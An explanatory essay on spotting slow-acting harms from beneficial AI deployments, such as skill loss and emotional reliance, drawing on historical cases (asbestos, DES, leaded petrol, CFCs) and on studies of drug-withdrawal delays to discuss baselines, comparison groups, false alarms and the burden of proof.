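# Acting on early warnings of slow-acting harms from beneficial AI deployments

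## Why slow-acting harms from useful products are hard to see

A slow-acting harm appears, or becomes measurable, long after people start using a product. Asbestos insulated buildings and leaded petrol kept engines running smoothly for decades before governments restricted them for damaging people's health. Because both were useful, they stayed in use long enough to hurt many people. Artificial intelligence could cause similar harms. Chatbots, tutors and coding assistants give help that users notice within minutes, but a loss of skill or a dependence on a chatbot for company could take years to show. People monitoring for such effects must choose what to measure before they know what the harm is, and decide how much proof to require while users are still benefiting.

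### Three kinds of slow-acting harm

The simplest kind of slow-acting harm is delayed injury to a person. Somebody breathes in asbestos dust, feels nothing, and decades later develops mesothelioma, a cancer. By then the person may have stopped using the product or working near it, so investigators must either reconstruct who was exposed from old records or follow users for many years.

Other harms build up with exposure, which covers how much, how long and in what way a person or institution has used a product. A single use does nothing measurable. Lead from exhaust fumes, for example, accumulated in the body over time. Skill loss (a decline in a person's unaided ability after relying on a tool) would probably follow the same pattern if AI tools cause it. So would emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company that displaces other relationships or is hard to stop.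 Averages can hide these harms, because the figures for all users may look fine when only the heaviest 5% suffer.

Other harms affect an institution or a shared resource, and show only when enough people use the product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, harmed people indirectly, by damaging the ozone layer and exposing users and non-users alike to more ultraviolet radiation. AI could cause a similar kind of harm in schools. A pupil who has a chatbot write an essay gets a better mark, but once most pupils do it, teachers can no longer judge from essays what anyone knows, and the pupils who wrote their own lose out as well. Comparing users with non-users would reveal little, because both are harmed; researchers would have to compare whole schools, towns or countries. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than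 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the term "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, including labour-market disruption and threats to human autonomy.

### Four parts of delay

The time between a product's launch and the end of the exposure has four parts. Latency is the time between exposure and the harm it causes. Detection lag runs from the first occurrence of the harm to the first credible warning of it. Decision lag runs from that warning to effective action, such as a binding rule. Removal time is how long people who depend on the product need before they can do without it.

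In a hypothetical case, a publisher launches an AI reading tutor for five-year-olds, and 100,000 children start using it every year. The children like it, and their early marks rise.

| Year | Event | Part of the delay that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Schools adopt the tutor | |
| 6 | The first pupils, now eleven, struggle to read long texts alone | Latency: 6 years |
| 9 | A researcher compares them with pupils elsewhere and publishes a credible warning | Detection lag: 3 years |
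| 13 | The education ministry orders schools to stop using the tutor with beginners | Decision lag: 4 years |
| 15 | Schools have retrained teachers and bought other materials | Removal time: 2 years |

By year 15, 1.5 million children have learned to read with the tutor. If the researcher had raised the alarm on the day the first pupils struggled, and the ministry had acted the next morning, exposure would still have lasted eight years and reached 800,000 children. The other 700,000 were exposed because detection and decision were slow. Latency also means that new cases keep appearing for six years after exposure stops, because a child who starts in the last weeks before the tutor disappears turns eleven in year 21. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies on hazards that governments tackled late, describes this effect for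 asbestos and CFCs as "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences".

A slower launch or a better test could have reduced the 800,000. If only 5,000 children a year had started using the tutor in the first six years, 30,000 would have started with it in that time instead of 600,000, but the other 570,000 would have gone without a tutor that, as far as anyone knew, was simply good. If someone had given the pupils an ordinary printed book at age eight, the weakness might have shown in year 3. In that case, the harm already existed in year 3 and the apparent latency between years 3 and 6 was detection lag, so the line between the two depends on what people measure.

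The time it takes to remove a product is easy to overlook because it starts only after people have settled whether to remove it. AI companies already face a mild form of this delay. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page for software developers sets a minimum of six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT, then brought it back after some paying users objected that they needed more time to move their work. The company eventually set GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Those users had a newer model from the same company to switch to. Removing a whole type of product, with nothing to replace it, would presumably be much harder.

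### How usefulness hides harm

The benefits of a useful product appear quickly and are easy to trace to it. A pupil who gets an explanation from an AI reading tutor in ten seconds knows what helped, but one who struggles with a novel six years later is unlikely to think of the tutor. Decision-makers face the same imbalance. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are concrete, come soon and fall on known parties, while the consequences of inaction are vaguer, more widely spread and later. The tutor's publisher can estimate the sales it would lose to a ban, but the children who would have read better without the tutor can't tell that it affected them.

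The harm also tends to resemble common troubles that have other causes. Suppose that a fifth of teenagers feel lonely in any given year, and that a companion app (a chatbot that acts as a friend) makes one in a hundred of the others lonely too. Among a million teenage users, 200,000 would have been lonely anyway, and the app adds 8,000. A school counsellor who sees fifty lonely users will meet about two whose loneliness comes from the app, and can't tell which two. If the app had instead caused 8,000 cases of a disease that normally affects one person in a million, doctors would have noticed quickly. Researchers could in principle detect the rise from 20% to 20.8% with a survey, but they would need about 40,000 users and as many non-users to have an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 5% significance level.

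Even that survey could give the wrong answer, because users choose the product themselves. If lonely teenagers are somewhat more likely to download a companion app, its users will be lonelier than non-users from the first day, and the app will seem to have caused loneliness that was already there. If sociable teenagers from well-off homes try new apps first, the app will look protective and a real harm will stay hidden. Either gap could easily exceed 0.8 percentage points. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

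Finally, useful products spread fast, and few have spread as fast as AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). When a product spreads this fast, a very large number of people can be in the latency period at once, before the earliest users show any sign of harm.

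### What a fair comparison needs

To tell whether a product has changed an outcome, researchers first want a baseline, a measurement of that outcome that has to be taken before the product is widely used. A baseline is rarely enough on its own, because other things change over the same years. If reading scores fall from 100 to 94 after schools adopt an AI tutor, the cause may be the tutor, smartphones, or a shortage of teachers.

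Researchers therefore need a comparison group of people or places with little or no exposure. If scores in schools without the tutor fell from 100 to 97 over the same period, then three of the six points probably have some other cause, and the tutor may have caused the other three. This estimate works only if scores in both sets of schools would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when schools choose whether to use the tutor. A holdout addresses this problem. It is a comparison group created by withholding or delaying a product or feature for a few randomly chosen users, so that their own inclinations don't determine who goes without it.

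Slow-acting harms become harder to detect as a population approaches saturation, when nearly everyone is exposed and no good comparison group is left. The world as a whole is far from saturated with AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. But use varies widely between countries. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts use among working-age people in the first quarter of 2026 at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States, with 26 economies above 30%.

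Many of those 6.8 billion people are also poor comparisons for the people exposed. An estimated 3.7 billion people do not use the internet at all, and a farmer without a connection differs from a law student in Dubai in too many other ways. Researchers need unexposed people who otherwise resemble the exposed, such as other law students or other junior programmers. Nearly everyone in some of these groups will be exposed long before a national average shows it, so researchers have less time to establish a baseline or find a comparison group for them.

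### Two ways of being wrong

Post-market monitoring, the systematic study of a product's effects after release, usually begins with a signal. A signal is information that suggests a possible new harm strongly enough to justify investigation but doesn't prove it, such as a cluster of complaints or a dip in one school district's scores. The response can result in a missed harm, where no one acts in time on a real harm, or a false alarm, where someone acts against a harm that turns out not to exist.

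A false alarm can do serious harm. Suppose the reading tutor was harmless, and the schools without it differed only because their pupils had richer parents. The ministry's order then takes a good teaching aid away from 100,000 children every year. Nobody may find out, because schools that stop using the tutor stop producing evidence about it. A missed harm tends to surface eventually, as more people are injured. History books therefore contain many more missed harms than false alarms, which makes false alarms look rarer than they are. The European Environment Agency built its collection from fourteen well-known hazards, so it is useful for studying how warnings go unheeded but of little use for estimating how often they are mistaken.

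The balance between the two errors depends on the standard of evidence, which is how strong the case for harm must be before a given action is allowed or required. With the same data, a looser standard catches more real harms but produces more false alarms, and a stricter one does the reverse. Only better data reduces both errors. The standard can vary with the action, since an unnecessary study does far less damage than an unnecessary ban. The people in charge can also settle the standard early by agreeing in advance on a trigger, which is a measured result that will set off a specified response.

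The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to settle whether to act or wait when evidence is incomplete. It holds that serious or irreversible threats may justify action before anyone has proved cause and effect. Governments adopted a version of it at a United Nations conference in 1992, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This wording is more modest than the principle's reputation suggests, because it rules out only one reason for delay, and only for grave threats and cost-effective measures. It does not specify how much evidence short of certainty is enough, and it covers only the environment, so applying it to chatbots requires a separate argument.

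Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" for AI. General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", which may become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave societies exposed to serious harm. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980: people cannot easily foresee a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then it is hard to change. Slow-acting harms make the dilemma worse because nobody can observe them directly until they appear. If an injury takes six years to appear, more research funding won't make it directly observable in year three, though an early sign such as the printed-book test might point to it.

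Unlike asbestos, AI products keep changing while researchers wait for slow harms to appear. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese technology report, counts 14 flagship models released by Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, about one every 19 days. Users switch almost as quickly. Cawley's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (2026) reports data from the web-hosting company Vercel that give models a half-life of six weeks. Any study lasting several years will therefore describe people who used many models, most of them retired before the results come out. Whether the findings still apply depends on the cause of the harm. If one model caused it by flattering users, the next model may already have fixed the problem. If it comes from people no longer doing a task themselves, a better model could make it worse, and a record of how each person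 used the tools will be more useful than a list of the versions they had.

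## How earlier slow-acting harms were detected

Investigators have detected different kinds of slow-acting harm in different ways. By studying a few dozen patients, doctors traced rare cancers to asbestos and to DES, a drug given to pregnant women. Lead from petrol slightly lowered the intelligence of a generation of children. The effect was too small for a doctor to notice in any one child, so researchers had to measure large groups. Chemists predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer eleven years before anyone reported a hole in it.

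Much of this history comes from the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings*. For the first, the European Environment Agency asked each author when the first credible warning came, what regulators did about it, what that cost, and what others could learn. Many of the authors had taken part in the events, so they knew the evidence well but had also taken sides. Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of asbestos-related mesothelioma, and Herbert Needleman later co-wrote a chapter on leaded petrol that describes his own research. The editors of the first volume also asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms, but found none they considered sound. For the second volume, in 2013, the agency had researchers examine about 80 suspected false alarms.

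### Asbestos: three diseases, three methods

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that does not burn. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers were selling more than 100 asbestos products. It insulated boilers, lined brakes and slowed fires. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, cites a 1919 estimate that the mineral could have prevented 95% of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires during the 1870s and 1880s.

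Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, gave the first credible warning about asbestos in 1898. She reported lung injuries among asbestos workers, and a government medical inspector who examined the dust under a microscope saw sharp, glass-like particles. Deane explained that the harm was easy to miss because every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive in it, the others having died or left. She said only comparative death statistics could correct that impression, but nobody collected them. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people from his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust. The inquiry did not check the man's story, and it left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

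In 1930, two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, published a study of 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the job to 66% among those with at least twenty, a pattern that is hard to explain by anything other than asbestos exposure. The true rate was probably higher, because the inspectors examined only current workers and so missed anyone who had left through ill health. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust regulations in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

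Lung cancer was harder to attribute to asbestos because it has other causes. German authorities accepted the link in 1938, when the disease was still fairly uncommon. In Britain, three in-house investigations at Turner Brothers, a large asbestos manufacturer, found no excess of lung cancer, but the company's doctor admitted he knew no statistics. The company then asked Richard Doll, an independent epidemiologist, to investigate. Doll reported in 1955 that workers with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the expected risk, and he published despite the directors' attempts to stop him. By then smoking was causing so much lung cancer that it was difficult to tell how much was due to asbestos. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty. The British government took another thirty years to accept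 that asbestos lung cancer deserved compensation, and then only in people who also had asbestosis.

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was so rare that a local doctor could notice a cluster of cases. In 1955 Dr Sleggs saw several near the asbestos mines of South Africa and sent some to a pathologist, Dr Wagner. The two toured the mining areas and asked families and workmates how each patient might have been exposed to asbestos. They found earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, and for some of those patients the only exposure was playing on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted asbestos as the cause by 1964, four years after the findings were published. The disease takes about forty years on average to develop, so the doctors were seeing the results of exposure from around the First World War.

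Companies could always answer all of these findings by pointing out that dust levels had since fallen, because a disease that takes decades to appear reflects the conditions of decades ago. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in knowledge the "latency lacuna". Studies of AI users will face the same problem because models change so quickly. Britain adopted a ban on all asbestos in 1998, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union followed within a year. By then researchers expected between 250,000 and 400,000 asbestos deaths in the EU over the next 35 years.

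### DES: eight patients and thirty-two controls

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, which chemists in Britain first made in 1938. From the 1940s, doctors in the United States prescribed it to prevent miscarriage. In *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol During Pregnancy Have Therapeutic Value?* (1953), William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago described a trial in which 840 pregnant women took DES and 806 took a placebo. The drug did not reduce miscarriages or premature births. But the trial did not reveal any danger either, and many doctors went on prescribing DES for nearly two more decades.

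DES endangered the daughters of women who took it while pregnant, and the harm took 15 to 22 years to appear. An obstetrician who prescribed it in 1950 was therefore very unlikely to see the baby again as a cancer patient. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw a handful of young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at that age. Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer looked for a common cause and published their findings in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971).

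The study of DES and cancer was a case-control study, which starts with people who have a disease and looks back at their exposures. Researchers matched each of eight patients with four healthy women born in the same hospital within a few days of her, then interviewed all 40 mothers. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the other 32. If the drug were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven exposed mothers would be mothers of patients would be about one in 2.3 million.

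That calculation rules out chance but not every other explanation. Six of the eight patients' mothers had lost an earlier pregnancy, against five of the 32 controls' mothers, and doctors prescribed DES because of such losses. Whatever caused the miscarriages might, in principle, also have caused the cancer. But within months, investigators in New York found five more patients through the state's cancer registry, and all five mothers had taken synthetic oestrogens. The US Food and Drug Administration warned doctors in November 1971 not to give DES to pregnant women, seven months after the Boston paper appeared. During the 1970s the United States also stopped farmers from using DES to fatten cattle, and the European Community did the same in 1987.

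About one in a thousand exposed daughters developed this cancer. Other injuries were far more common but came to light more slowly. Robert Hoover and colleagues, in *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011), estimated that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 15.5% of unexposed women. Infertility has many causes, so a doctor seeing an infertile patient had no reason to ask what her mother had taken while pregnant decades earlier. Researchers knew to study these women because the much rarer cancer had already been linked to the drug.

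### Leaded petrol: a small effect on nearly everyone

Leaded petrol is the closest match to the harms that people fear from AI, because children with moderate amounts of lead in their blood had no distinctive disease. Car engines of the early 1920s were prone to "knock", in which fuel ignites too soon. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon stopped it, which allowed more powerful engines. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that the treatment cost about a penny a gallon. Alcohol also prevented knock, and Midgley had driven a car on an alcohol-petrol blend in 1921 to promote it, but alcohol cost more. By 1925, when he had a lead business to protect, he was telling fellow chemists that there was no alternative to lead.

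Warnings about leaded petrol came before it went on sale. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. When the service asked General Motors about this, Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Sales began in February 1923. In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive died of lead poisoning within a week, some after violent hallucinations. Their deaths proved that concentrated tetraethyl lead was lethal, but the companies could argue that this did not apply to traces in exhaust fumes. In an April 1925 speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that conditions would worsen "so gradually"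 that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

At a Public Health Service conference on leaded petrol on 20 May 1925, Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales would already have produced some poisonings if the petrol were dangerous. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, was paying him as a consultant. His argument assumed that any harm would appear within about two years and show up in ordinary health records. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep investigating, but the government did not. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Ethyl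 Corporation and General Motors paid for every study of the additive for the next forty years.

The most influential of those studies had a faulty comparison group. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, compared men who handled the additive with other men in the same plant. He found lead in the excreta of both groups and concluded that the lead was natural and could not be doing much harm. His critics pointed out that everyone in the plant might be breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted the criticism and went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City, where he found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers. He took this as proof that people had always carried lead, but the villagers had been contaminated too.

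Clair Patterson, a geochemist in California, discovered the mistake through his work on the age of the Earth. He had calculated the age from traces of lead in rock, and stray lead kept getting into his samples. He developed extremely clean laboratory methods to keep it out, then used them to measure lead in old Greenland ice, ancient mummies and deep Pacific fish. In 1965 he argued that the amount of lead in modern people was typical but not natural. He and his colleagues put it at about 600 times the pre-industrial level. His work in effect recovered a baseline from before the exposure began, forty years after it was last possible to measure one directly.

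High levels of lead did not yet prove injury. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting the first US health-based rule on lead in petrol at the Environmental Protection Agency. They thought Patterson was probably right, but they could not derive a limit from his findings and feared that the industry would attack his work in court. They relied instead on evidence that children were taking in lead from roadside dust and dirt. The agency issued the rule in December 1973, and it survived a legal challenge in 1976. Meanwhile, carmakers were fitting catalytic converters to reduce exhaust pollution. Lead ruins these converters, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of the health rule.

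The best-known evidence of harm to children came six years after the rule. Herbert Needleman and colleagues collected milk teeth, which store lead and so record exposure in early childhood. In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children with elevated dentine lead* (1979), they compared 58 children whose teeth contained a lot of lead with 100 whose teeth contained little. The high-lead children did worse on an IQ test and on measures of speech processing and attention, and none of 39 other variables explained the gap. Unmeasured differences between families near busy roads and other families could still have explained it, but *Lead in petrol* (1990), a review of the evidence, found that studies following children over time had reached the same conclusion after allowing for social background.

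Needleman and Gee put the loss at about five IQ points, which the industry dismissed as small. But a small shift in the average greatly changes how many people score at the extremes. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of children score below 70. If every child scored five points lower, that share would rise to 4.8%, or 25,000 more children in every million. The share scoring above 130 would fall from 2.3% to 1%, and a teacher with thirty pupils would notice neither change.

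Researchers could not have detected the effects of still lower exposures while leaded petrol was in general use. As Bridbord and Hanson point out, virtually every American child then had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, so there was no one to compare them with. Researchers could show that such levels were harmful only after the phase-out produced children with less lead, so regulators could not have obtained that evidence without acting first.

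The fall in blood lead also confirmed that much of the lead had come from petrol. The United States began measuring blood lead in a national health survey in 1976. By 1980 refiners were using half as much lead, and the average American's blood lead had dropped by 37%. The average for children fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 3.2 in 1991. Some of this decline occurred because manufacturers were also removing lead from food cans and house paint. Angrand, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, note that blood lead in Christchurch, New Zealand, fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead content of petrol stayed the same. But they found that blood lead fell alongside the removal of leaded petrol in every country they examined, and those countries acted at different times, so a coincidence is very unlikely. The United States completed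 its phase-out in 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

### CFCs: a warning from chemistry

Midgley went on to help develop CFCs in the late 1920s. They replaced refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were toxic or flammable, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also lets them last for decades in the air, long enough to drift up to the ozone layer in the stratosphere.

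In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light breaks a CFC molecule apart and frees a chlorine atom. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). It then gives up that oxygen atom to another loose one, which makes more ordinary oxygen and frees the chlorine to start again:

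Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Since destroying ozone doesn't use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone when Molina and Rowland published this argument. According to *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021), scientists expected noticeable losses only around the middle of the 21st century.

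The US Congress held hearings before the end of 1974. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes how American policymakers began with "nonessential" uses, for which substitutes already existed, and put off the harder ones. Spray cans for products such as deodorant and hairspray made up about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and by 1978 North America had eliminated CFCs from spray cans except for essential uses such as medicine. Consumers lost very little, but most other countries did nothing, and growth in other uses soon cancelled out the reduction. The case for further action seemed to weaken in 1982, when a US National Academy of Sciences report suggested that the threat was smaller than earlier estimates had implied.

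In May 1985, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. A long series of routine measurements at a research station let them compare each spring with those of the 1950s and 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as possible errors. The 1974 argument that chlorofluorocarbons would deplete ozone was right about the chemicals but badly wrong about when and where serious damage would appear, because it left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds.

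Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it has since ended almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting substances. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement". Willi and colleagues calculate that an immediate worldwide response, using technology available in the mid-1970s, would have made the ozone hole smaller and led to an earlier recovery, but they do not call the slower response unreasonable, given how uncertain the science was. The early warning was still useful, even in countries that ignored it. Chemists already had an explanation to test when the hole appeared, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified a leading substitute in 1976.

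### Which methods could detect harm from AI

| Detection route | Where it worked | What it requires | Promise for social and mental effects of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observant clinician and a rare outcome | Mesothelioma; cancer in the daughters of women who took DES | A disease so unusual that a few cases stand out, and many people without the exposure | Poor, except for unusual and severe cases |
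| A workplace cohort | Asbestosis in 1930; asbestos lung cancer in 1955 | Records of who was exposed and for how long, including people who left | Good for skill loss |
| A mechanism known in advance | CFCs in 1974 | A theory reliable enough to predict harm before anyone sees it | Fair for choosing what to measure; poor for estimating size |
| A lasting record of individual exposure | Lead in milk teeth in 1979 | A trace of past use that does not depend on memory | Good, if companies keep usage records and researchers can obtain them |
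| A population survey against a baseline | Lead in ice and blood; ozone over Antarctica | The same measurement, repeated for years, starting early | Good for small, widespread effects, but weak on causes |

The first route depends most on a rare and distinctive outcome, which most of the suspected harms of AI lack. Loneliness, poor concentration and weak writing were all common before chatbots existed. Widespread use also makes a small cluster of cases less informative. Suppose doctors find eight teenagers with the same strange symptoms, and all eight use chatbots. If nine in ten teenagers use them, all eight would be users by chance 43% of the time. The Boston doctors could learn so much from eight patients because few mothers had taken DES. A psychiatrist might still recognise a delusion about a chatbot, and such a case would be worth reporting. But researchers could learn little about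 milder and more common effects from even a reliable count of severe cases, just as they could not estimate infertility from the DES cancers.

Workplaces look more promising, at least for skill loss. An employer usually knows which programmers have an AI assistant and when they got it, and could test how well they find faults in code without it. If the assistant erodes this skill, those who have used it longest and most heavily should show the largest decline. Researchers would have to track down former employees, because those who can no longer do the job may have left, as Deane pointed out in 1898. They would also need independent access to the records. In the early 1960s Irving Selikoff, an American doctor, had to use trade union records to study asbestos workers because a manufacturer would not open its own.

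AI companies' account histories could provide a record of past exposure, as milk teeth did in Needleman's lead research. They could show how much a person used a chatbot at fourteen, and for what, long after that person has forgotten. The histories would be incomplete, because people switch between products and share accounts. They also contain far more private information than a tooth does, so researchers would need each user's consent, and users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

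Repeated surveys are probably the only way to detect a slight effect on most of the population. A country could give a sample of pupils the same unaided reading and writing tests every year, and ask them the same questions about friendship and loneliness. Researchers studying lead had two advantages that AI researchers will not have. Lead in blood can only come from exposure to lead, whereas a drop in reading scores could have many causes, so a survey would need to be paired with comparisons between heavy and light users of AI. Patterson could also recover a lost baseline from ice, but there is no natural record of how long a twelve-year-old could concentrate in 2019, so that baseline exists only if somebody tested pupils at the time.

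Theory can help decide what those surveys should measure. Psychologists have good reason to expect people to get worse at tasks they stop practising, so unaided performance is an obvious thing to test. But they cannot calculate the loss the way chemists calculated ozone loss, because people adapt. A programmer who stops writing routine code may forget how but become better at designing whole systems. A prediction this imprecise could justify a small precaution, such as having pupils write one essay a term by hand, but it would be a weak reason to take a useful tutor away from them.

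## How long warnings were discounted, and why

Britain banned asbestos a century after Lucy Deane's report, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors about DES seven months after the Boston study appeared. To find the usual delay between a warning and action, researchers need many cases they can measure in the same way. Medicines provide such cases because records often show when a drug went on sale, when somebody first reported a problem and when the drug left the market.

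### Delays in withdrawing medicines

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied medicines that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of suspected side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. The table gives the median delays, with the range for the middle half of cases in brackets.

| Stage | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
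|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported side effect | 8 years (2–20) | 4 years (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal in any country | 6 years (1–15) | 3 years (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years (6–34) | 10 years (3–19) |

The wait before the first report is the latency plus the detection lag. The wait after it is a rough measure of the decision lag, and probably an overestimate, because a first report could be one doctor's letter about one patient.

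First reports came sooner for newer drugs, but the wait between report and withdrawal did not shorten consistently. Still, from 1985 onwards, over 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole set. Comparisons by launch date make delays for newer drugs look shorter, however, because the researchers' search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2005 could be on their list only if it was withdrawn within nine years of launch.

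The years of waiting often did not produce better evidence. In 330 of the 462 cases (71%), the best evidence available before withdrawal was still case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients. Randomised trials, or reviews of several studies, supported only 33 withdrawals. The share relying on case reports fell from 85% of withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched between 2000 and 2008, but the later group contains only 26 drugs.

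Even deaths did not always bring a quick response. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47% were not withdrawn in any country for more than two years. When the deaths followed overdoses, withdrawal took 13 years on average, compared with four years when patients had taken normal doses. Perhaps regulators found it easier to blame an overdose on the patient than on the drug. An AI company could similarly blame harm from a chatbot on people who use it for ten hours a day.

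Milder action, such as adding a warning, can come sooner. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, before trials had confirmed their benefit. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them, typically about two years after approval. It had added warnings to 33 drugs, but only two had left the market for safety reasons. The study did not include cancer drugs approved in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether early approval caused more problems. It also counted from approval, not from the first warning, so its two years are not comparable with the six years above.

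Most of the side effects in these studies were not especially slow-acting. Liver damage was the most common reason for withdrawal among the 462 medicines, and cancer was a factor in only 13% of cases. Regulators took years to act even on harms that doctors could often see in their own patients, so they would probably take longer to act on a gradual loss of skill.

### The burden of proof

A medicine's maker has to show that the benefits outweigh the harms before it goes on sale, but afterwards whoever suspects harm often has to do the work of proving it. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) covers twenty severe reactions to fifteen drugs and a hip implant, all products the FDA had considered removing from the market. Doctors produced seven of the twenty original reports without funding.

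Two cardiologists in different states separately told the maker of fenfluramine-phentermine, a weight-loss treatment, about patients with damaged heart valves. Company employees reportedly told each of them that the drug was an unlikely cause. The cardiologists combined their cases and published them in 1997, and the treatment left the market that year. The FDA had been receiving reports of the same damage for several months, but had filed them with many other complaints about the drugs and found them hard to interpret.

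The Wingspread Consensus Statement, a strong version of the precautionary principle, would place the burden of proof on a product's maker once there is a threat to health. Onakpoya and colleagues think that drug agencies have often followed this principle, since they withdrew so many drugs on weak evidence. If so, the agencies generally acted late. The principle also has a practical limit, because no company can prove that thirty years of use will be harmless; it can only look for harm and publish what it finds.

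AI companies face lighter testing requirements than drug makers. In most countries, they can release a general-purpose chatbot without first studying how years of use affect people.

### Research that makers fund or hold

Companies often control research on their own products, and the lead industry's long control of research on its additive was an extreme case. Grandjean notes in *Science for precautionary decision‑making*, a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, that studies with drug-industry support are much more likely to find a drug safe and effective than studies without it. This may be partly because companies pay to test the drugs they expect to succeed. It is harder to excuse that only two of eight deaths linked to the drug dithiazanine iodide reached the medical literature, while the other six appeared in a company brochure. Bennett and colleagues put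 the criminal fines for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about severe reactions to four drugs at $1.7 billion.

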